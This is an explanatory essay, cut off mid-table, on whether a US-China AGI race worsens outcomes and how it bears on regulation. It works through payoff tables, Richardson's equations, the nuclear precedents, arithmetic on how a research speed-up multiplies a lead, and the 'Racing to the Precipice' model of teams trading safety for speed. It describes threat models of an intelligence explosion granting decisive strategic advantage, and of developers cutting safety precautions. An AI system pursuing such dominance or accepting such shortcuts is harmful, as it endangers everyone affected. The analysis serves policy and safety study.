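# AI arms races and great-power competition: do they worsen outcomes, and do they make AGI regulation harder or easier?

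## What an arms race is, and whether there is one over AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. People dispute whether one exists yet, but most writers on the subject treat it as still to come. A state or company that expected a very large advantage from building AGI first would have reason to race its rivals, and perhaps to take risks it would otherwise avoid. This raises the questions of whether such a race makes outcomes worse, for the racers and for everyone else, and whether rivalry between great powers makes AGI harder or easier to regulate. Great powers are states able to shape world affairs by their own military and economic strength, here chiefly the United States and China. Regulation here means binding limits on how people develop or use AGI, whether one state sets them or several agree on them.

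*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that regulation would have to be global, because one nation's refusal might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the record on nuclear disarmament and climate change is not encouraging. It then reports two opposing views on whether AGI would make international cooperation easier or harder. Carl Shulman thinks AGI could destabilise the world to an unprecedented degree, which might make leaders cooperate more than they usually do. Mark Gubrud, the physicist whom the paper credits with introducing the term AGI, expects automation to make countries more self-reliant and cooperation considerably harder. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not choose between these views. They call an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios and generally support regulation, but acknowledge that its most effective form remains unclear.

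### Two games and a dilemma

Game theory helps show what Shulman and Gubrud disagree about. Suppose two states each choose between racing and restraint, which might mean building AGI slowly under agreed limits. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

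| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing earns A one point more either way, so A would race even if it fully trusted B to hold back. A penalty of more than one point on any state that races would make holding back the better choice for both.

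A stag hunt differs in one respect. Racing alone is now worth less than joint restraint.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers restraint if it trusts B to restrain, and races if it does not. If p is the probability that B restrains, then with these payoffs restraint is worth 1 + 3p to A and racing is worth 2 + p, so A should restrain when p is above one half. Reassurance and good information about B can therefore be enough to get A to restrain, without any penalty for racing.

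Shulman's argument can be read as a claim that AGI belongs in the second table. If leaders come to believe that an AGI built in a hurry endangers its own builder, they will expect to gain less from racing alone, perhaps less than from joint restraint. Gubrud's argument suggests the opposite, since a state that needs its rivals less also loses less by falling out with them. Because the payoffs are what governments believe them to be, the mathematics alone cannot show which argument applies.

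States can also come to mistrust each other when neither wants a contest. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to respond. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. In their account, when one country invests faster, the other sees aggressive intent and responds, and the first then takes that response as proof that the threat was real.

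### What counts as an arms race

The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* defines an arms race strictly. War between the parties must be possible, each must be increasing the number or quality of its weapons, and each must be doing so in response to the other, to match or overcome its strength. Two states that modernise their armies in the same decade for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race.

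The entry also rejects looser uses of the phrase, such as an arms race in baseball players' steroids or in the miniaturisation of microchips. Its reason is that arms races raise a special fear, that they feed a spiral of hostility that ends in war, and nobody expects chipmakers to fight each other. Ordinary commercial competition, however fierce, is therefore not an arms race.

A technology race, by contrast, is a contest to reach a technical goal first, whether or not the goal is a weapon. A commenter drew this distinction in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of a mathematical model of competing AI developers. The commenter wrote that in an arms race you want to stay ahead in case of a fight, whereas with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) you want to reach the goal first. Another commenter replied that developers will probably build many weaker but useful systems before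 AGI, so they try to stay ahead throughout. The first commenter agreed that this would be true of gradual development, but maintained the distinction for the case where someone builds a superintelligence more or less from scratch.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" altogether, because AI has no finish line like planting a flag on the Moon. That is a reason not to call AI development a technology race, but a much weaker reason not to call it an arms race, since arms races have no finish line either. Arbel and Tokson themselves describe military AI as an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Whether AGI would be a finish line depends on whether its first builder could turn a lead into lasting dominance.

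Talk of an arms race may have effects whether or not there is one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence."

### Richardson's equations

In the 1930s the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put the mutual dependence into two equations. Let x be the arms of state A and y the arms of state B. Then:

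dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l how strongly B reacts to A's. The terms ax and by slow this growth, because the more arms a state has, the more they cost to maintain and the less willing it is to add to them. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its neighbour were unarmed.

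The build-up settles if ab, the product of the two drags, is greater than kl, the product of the two reactions. A's stock then comes to rest at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), and B's at (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If kl is greater than ab and both states have some grievance, the stocks grow without limit. For example, if a = b = 0.2 and g = h = 1, each stock settles at 10 units when k = l = 0.1. When k = l = 0.3, both grow faster and faster until something outside the equations, such as war or bankruptcy, stops them.

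Richardson found that the equations were a good fit for the defence budgets of the two European alliances just before 1914, though he had only a handful of yearly figures. He also said they described only what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations are useful here mostly for sharpening the definition of an arms race, which requires both k and l to be above zero. The y that A reacts to is A's estimate of B's stock of arms, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

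### The Manhattan Project and the missile gap

The American programme that built the first atomic bomb began out of fear of a German one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the possibility. German physicists worked on uranium, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. A modest research effort continued but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender.

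On the strict definition, the United States and Germany were not in an atomic arms race. The Americans were reacting to the Germans, but the Germans were hardly reacting to the Americans, so one of Richardson's two coefficients was close to zero. It was a technology race with only one serious competitor. The American effort also gave the Soviet Union a real bomb to react to, and the Soviet test of 1949 began an arms race that meets every part of the definition.

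The Americans were not necessarily foolish to start. In 1942 they could not tell how far the German programme had advanced, Germany had excellent physicists, and the result would have been appalling if the Americans had held back and Germany had built a bomb first. A participant in the *AI arms race* discussion made this point by asking how people would feel about the bomb race had Hitler paid more attention to his nuclear programme. The later decision to carry on at full speed after the evidence about the German programme had come in looks worse, although by then the Americans also had the war with Japan as a motive.

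In the "missile gap" scare, the United States had a real rival but overestimated its arsenal. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-produced missiles, and American intelligence forecast that he would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was probably too high, and the United States was well ahead.

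Unlike the wartime bomb project, this episode was part of a real arms race, because each side was arming against the other. The mistake was in the size of y, and it was still expensive. Kennedy's government went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles after learning that the gap did not exist, continuing a policy that the wrong estimate had helped to justify. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the American stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 18,000 in 1960 to 32,000 by 1967, far more than deterrence seemed to need.

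### The United States and China in 2026

The American government describes itself as racing. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, says the plan depicts a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of military systems, arguing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as people want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

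That recommendation is unusual in naming AGI. The Action Plan's stated goal is the largest AI "ecosystem", along with the resulting power over standards and economic and military benefits. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article, describes a change between two administrations. Officials under President Biden adopted the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Under President Trump, several advisers have rejected that idea. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Rendall and colleagues also take the repeated loosening of the chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

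China's government says it wants to lead in AI too. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in the technology by 2030. It is much less clear whether the government wants AGI in particular. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI across industry, with the economy and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only to promise that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefit a country through wide use rather than through being the first to develop them.

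China's conduct seems to match the documents. A state racing to AGI by the American approach of training ever larger models on ever more chips would presumably concentrate its scarce computing power in one effort, but Transformer finds no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI will need a body to act on the physical world.

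There is evidence on the other side:

- The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. Their spending is far smaller than that of the American companies (Zhipu raised about $2 billion where Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI), but DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI had shown that such a model could work.
- Rendall and colleagues limit their own judgement to how China talks and behaves in public. A secret programme would not show up in a published plan.
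- Part of the restraint may be a matter of means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the restraint might not survive a better supply of either.

The last of these seems the most serious. A government that does not want to race and one that is not yet able to will publish much the same plans, but only the first will still be holding back in five years. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognized the importance of AGI but would compete in earnest once it did. Two years later, the documents neither show that this change has happened nor rule it out.

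These sources are not fully independent. Transformer's article rests largely on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh too. But anyone can check the Chinese plans, and the article quotes China specialists at Carnegie, Brookings and Stanford who read them in much the same way. An essay in The Wire China also calls the race to AGI a powerful but misleading narrative.

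Whether there is an arms race depends on which race one means. The two states are military rivals that could go to war, and both are developing AI with military uses, so an arms race in military AI is at least plausible, though proving it would require evidence that each is reacting to the other. The public record does not support the claim that the two governments are racing to AGI. The clearest race to AGI is commercial. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the competitors really trying to reach AGI first are mostly companies headquartered in the United States, competing with each other.

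### Whether talk of a race can start one

If the two governments are not yet racing to AGI, it matters whether saying that they are could start a race. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, discussed this worry after a friend suggested that publicising AI arms races might lead governments to take AGI seriously and start sooner. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed superhuman AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent its creation, even if it was dangerous, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

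Tomasik thought the risk of talking was small. Films had already spread the idea of very powerful AI, so silence would do little to contain it. He also thought that governments cannot design inspections or restrictions for a technology they do not understand, and that they would be less likely to panic if they considered the problem decades ahead, because they would see time for negotiations to work before they lost much ground. That last reason was stronger in 2013 than it is now. It assumed that AGI was far off and that most research was public, so a country could wait without falling far behind. Leading companies have since become secretive about their methods, and many researchers expect AGI within a decade.

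Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were more worried. They treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of danger. The possible harms they listed included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) similarly argues that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote from his later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that American-linked actors constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance.

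In Richardson's equations, talk could do this in two ways. It could raise each side's estimate of the other's efforts, as happened with the missile gap, or make each side react more strongly to a given estimate. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, even if it is not racing now. There is little direct evidence that this has begun. The best example in Transformer's account is from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, where a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American plan made life very hard for those in China who argue for safety guardrails. The remark shows how talk could encourage a race, by weakening the people inside a rival country who favour restraint, but one remark does not establish that Chinese policy has changed.

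Companies that benefit from lighter regulation, military contracts or government support have a motive to promote the idea of an AGI race, and they have promoted it hard. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. These companies could still be right, and some of those who warn about China plainly believe what they say.

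The counterargument is that ignoring a real rival is also dangerous. Aschenbrenner's *the free world must prevail* (2024) argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China can still compete, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. In both tables above, a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst outcome. If Aschenbrenner is right about the advantage, wrongly believing that China isn't racing would be far worse than wasting money.

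But the reply supports watching a rival closely more than it supports announcing a race. In the stag hunt, a government should hold back only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. It therefore needs an accurate estimate, and exaggerating the threat can push it into a race that neither side wanted. American officials in 1960 had good reason to worry about the Soviet Union, and they corrected their estimate of the threat by continuing to watch it, using satellite photographs.

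## Why being first might bring lasting power

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on his claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. That claim needs an argument, because being first does not always bring lasting power. The United States built the first atomic bomb but kept its monopoly for only four years. In 2011 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong suggested that AGI might be different because an AI arms race could be "winner-take-all", meaning that a small lead in research might end in power that no rival could challenge.

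### The winner-take-all argument

An AI that could replace people in almost every field could also replace AI researchers. It would design better AI, which would in turn design even better AI. This cycle might cause a rapid rise in AI ability, called an intelligence explosion. Research in other fields, including weapons, would speed up too.

Shulman and Armstrong imagine a government project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, that has sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses it to start an intelligence explosion. The leader's research then runs so much faster that rivals who were only months behind may fall many generations of technology behind before they can start an explosion of their own.

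They argue that a gap of that size might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A state that foresaw this would have strong reasons to hurry, either because it didn't trust its rivals with so much power or because it wanted the power for itself. It would also want its own government to control the most capable systems, and it might take safety risks that it would otherwise avoid.

AI-guided weapons such as drones play little part in this argument. A state whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones, so drones do little to change the balance between leading militaries. Shulman and Armstrong also doubted that any single generation of weapons would be decisive against the one just before it. They thought a leader was much more likely to win by being many generations ahead, which only faster research could make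 possible.

### Multiplying the lead by the speed-up

Shulman and Armstrong's abstract gives no figures for this step, but the arithmetic is simple. Call the progress that researchers make in a month without AGI an ordinary month. Let L be the leader's head start in months, and let s be the number of times faster that research goes once a state has AGI. On the day the leader gets AGI, the follower still has L months to go. While the follower covers that distance, the leader makes s × L ordinary months of progress. When the follower finally gets AGI, the gap is therefore:

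gap in ordinary months = s × L

| Head start | Research 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 weeks** | 4 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| **4 months** | 8 months | 40 months | 33 years |
| **9 months** | 18 months | 7½ years | 75 years |

If research moves at twice its ordinary speed, a four-month lead leaves the follower eight months behind at the ordinary pace, which is a familiar disadvantage. At a hundred times the ordinary speed, the same lead leaves it 400 months behind, or about 33 years, roughly the gap between the laboratories of 1993 and those of 2026.

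The formula assumes a sudden speed-up, but a gradual one has much the same effect. If the follower makes the same progress L months later, the gap at any moment equals the leader's progress over the last L months. The gap therefore widens as progress speeds up, even though the lead stays at L months.

Shulman and Armstrong looked at when the first five nuclear powers each first tested a bomb to get a sense of how long leads last: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States, and China was nineteen years behind. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it, so both countries would presumably have taken longer without that help.

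If a lead in AGI were as long as the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, even a modest speed-up in research would open a large gap. With a four-month lead, research would have to go twelve times faster to open a gap equal to those four years.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it measures how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and China trailed by seven months on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4. At its narrowest, it was four months.

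Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their makers do not release for download. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag grows to six months under a stricter test that requires the open model to outscore the closed one rather than reach a statistical near-tie. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached the previous November.

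Tests of hacking skill give similar results. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

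Estimates of the lag vary more for abilities other than hacking. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that America's standards institute, NIST, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across all the abilities it tested. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

Some reports suggest that the US has hardly any lead left over China. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

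These figures are consistent with the ones in months, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores only 5 percent higher than its GPT-5 on Epoch's index (158 versus 150), but it came out more than eight months later. The winner-take-all argument is about time, so the lag in months is the relevant measure.

The measured lag in months probably understates how far open-weight models trail the leader. Epoch notes that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of the weight rested on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best open model and the leader then grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5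 基准上线* (2026). Epoch also warns that American companies do not always release their most capable models, and a state or company that wanted to keep its lead would use those unreleased models.

This evidence seems to suggest a lead of three to nine months, with the upper half of that range more plausible. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, after leaving his post as White House AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months. If progress became a hundred times faster, even a three-month lead would equal 25 years of progress at the earlier pace.

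### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The speed-up matters much more than the lead, and there is less evidence about it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of research. A smaller speed-up is still possible, and this is one company's report about itself. But a frontier developer would be among the first to notice if its own models had doubled the pace of research.

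Epoch's scores allow a rough outside check. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 points a year, and then to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. By this measure, progress became about a third faster. The scores can't show how much of the difference came from AI helping researchers, because the companies were also buying more chips and nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index takes as much work as a point lower down.

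So faster research does not extend the leads of 2026 by much. At one and a half times the usual speed, a seven-month lead would be worth ten and a half months of ordinary research. But Shulman and Armstrong were writing about AI that can replace researchers, and we may learn little about it from tools that only help them. People limit the pace of research while they still have to do part of the work, so the pace could change abruptly once AI can do all of it. Anthropic's finding is therefore good evidence that the winner-take-all dynamic had not begun, but weak evidence about whether it ever will.

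### Limits of chips and energy

AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need computers. Suppose a quarter of today's research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, and AGI does everything else a hundred times faster. Research would then take about 26 percent as long (0.25 + 0.75/100), making it almost four times faster overall. A four-month lead would equal about 16 months of research at today's pace, instead of the 33 years it would equal if all research went a hundred times faster. For research to go fifty times faster overall, the part that AI cannot speed up would have to be only about 1 percent of today's research time.

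More chips would shorten the wait, but someone has to make, house and power them. Data centres and power stations usually take years to build. A leader with a four-month head start would have to work mostly with the machines it already had.

The usual reply is that AGI would need fewer experiments because it could test ideas on smaller models, choose its experiments better and write more efficient programs. This is plausible, since human researchers have done all three. But nobody knows whether AGI would cut the waiting time from a quarter to a hundredth, which would lengthen the lead from 16 months to nearly 17 years.

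### Copying the leader

A follower can also shorten the lead by copying. Besides spying, it can use distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. The forum post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* expresses a strong suspicion that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled its model from Anthropic's Claude Opus. Stealing a finished model could help even more, because the stolen files are the model itself, whereas a government whose spies stole a bomb design still had to build reactors and factories.

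Copying weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. According to the same post, distilled models tend to do well on common tasks and badly on unusual ones. Original research is full of unusual tasks. A leader can also stop selling access to its best model. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because American companies have begun to block distillation.

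Stealing the leader's AI also takes time. If spies cut a four-month lead to two weeks while research was going a hundred times faster than normal, the follower would still be behind by about four years of research at the normal pace. If the follower had fewer chips, it could run fewer copies of the AI it stole, so its research would go more slowly than the leader's from then on. Copying protects the follower best when the speed-up is small, which is also when being behind is less dangerous.

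### Slow diffusion through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than by inventing them first. He attributes the United States' overtaking of Britain before the First World War to its wider spread of machine production, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. If AI works the same way, a country that gets AGI a few months after a rival could still become more powerful than that rival by putting it to better use.

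Two contributors to the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also expect delays. Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. James Fearon, a political scientist, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production lines and an army that has learned to use it, each of which involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.

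One reply to Ding is that AGI might supply its own engineers. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them, and AGI is by definition able to do that intellectual work. A government seeking military dominance also needs to change only its laboratories and arms factories, which is a much smaller job than changing a whole economy. These replies address the shortage of skills better than they address Fearon's point, since a months-long lead in ideas could easily run out before the factories were ready.

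### Temporary gains and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Most technological leads are temporary and fall far short of this. A company with a better product earns more for a year or two, and a state with better missiles can bargain harder until its rival has them too.

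Even a four-year lead in nuclear weapons gave the United States only a temporary advantage. As late as 1948 it had only about fifty bombs. It might have kept its monopoly by threatening or attacking the Soviet Union, with a huge loss of life, but it chose not to. Shulman and Armstrong thought an intelligence explosion could let the leader keep its monopoly with far fewer deaths.

The formula shows why the leader would have to interfere with the follower to keep its lead. However fast research goes, a follower left alone will reach AGI, and every later stage, L months after the leader. If progress eventually slows because the easy discoveries run out, the follower catches up. A four-month head start becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop the follower, whether by force, by threats or by some means nobody has thought of yet. If the follower is China or the United States,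 the leader would have to stop a state that can destroy the leader's cities.

### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that AGI could do this, and he replies in detail to the winner-take-all view in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy but is still quite safe from invasion. The size of an attacker's economy or army therefore matters much less than it used to, and this would be true even if AGI made that economy enormous.

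To escape this position, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 200 separately hidden weapons, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.97 percent with each weapon. It could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, so it could not trust its estimates of these chances, and the defender could use decoys to make the strike harder.

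A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system, so the attacker wouldn't have to hit each weapon separately. Fearon replies that states already keep much of that system off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow the cyberattack with bombs or overthrow the rival's government.

He thinks defence looks even harder. An opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course in flight, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing a nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

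Fearon admits he has no answer to some imaginable AGI powers, such as the ability to brainwash a country's generals. But he thinks useful discussion of policy stops if writers can assume that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow.

Shulman and Armstrong's argument suggests an answer to Fearon, who pictures a countermeasure to each new threat. A state that is decades behind may be unable to devise one, or even to recognise the threat. An army of 1900 would not have known how to hide from the radar and satellites of 1975.

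History supports Fearon's view at the lower end of that range. The American Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970, and half a century of ordinary progress has not produced a defence that could stop a large attack by missiles of that age. So a 33-year gap might well not be enough, though a 75-year gap is harder to judge. The defender also has the advantage that its missiles and submarines already exist. The leader would have to invent, build and deploy the means of defeating them before its head start ran out, and faster research does little to shorten the time needed to build them.

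The winner-take-all argument is weakest in claiming that a lead of months could become lasting dominance over a nuclear power. The leader would need a very large speed-up, a way around the slowness of factories, and enough confidence to risk its own cities on an untested plan. None of this is impossible, but smaller gains are much more likely. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI in battle might seize border territory, as Azerbaijan did with the help of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He also allows that a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could temporarily make conventional forces much stronger.

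### Whether states would hurry

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more than the actual rate of progress, both for racing and for the temptation to attack a rival that seems about to win. If Fearon is right and governments do not realise it, they may race or fight for a decisive advantage that does not exist.

Even a government that takes AGI seriously could sensibly choose not to hurry. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, stealing or copying what it could, and relying on its ability to make better use of the result. China's published plans, which stress spreading AI through industry, would fit this strategy.

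Whether it is wise to follow rather than go first depends on how much AGI speeds up research. If AGI only doubles the pace, a follower four months behind trails by the equivalent of eight months of pre-AGI research and saves much of the cost of going first. If AGI multiplies the pace by a hundred, the same follower trails by the equivalent of 33 years and is gambling that its nuclear weapons will still protect it.

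## How a race can trade safety for speed

Developers who want to finish sooner may be tempted to save time on safety work. During the atomic bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the Earth's atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to delay while the team did more calculations and tests. The calculations suggested that ignition was improbable, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the bomb was tested.

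*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a competitor would give up and what would make it give up more. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and much of the later work on this subject builds on it.

### The model

There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

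A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ = 1, this lets the weakest possible team match the strongest possible team, provided the stronger team takes every precaution. If μ = 2, dropping all precautions closes only half the gap between them.

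A single team with no rivals would choose s = 1 and never cause a disaster, so all the danger in this model comes from competition. For competing teams, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No information.** Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a developer can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard AGI is. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

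Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore:

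1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, and 0 otherwise

**Private information.** Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. A strong team expects to win anyway, so it has little to gain from cutting corners and more to lose. If stronger teams still end up with higher scores, a team wins when all n − 1 others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Balancing gain against cost as before gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives a risk of:

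1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise

**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between them and s the leader's safety. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). It stays back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e. Averaging over the possible gaps gives a risk of:

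1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) otherwise

### Four worked cases

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk without information is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. With private information, en − e + 1 = 2, so the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 2) = 2/3. With public information, the last term is zero, so the risk is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The other cases work the same way.

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
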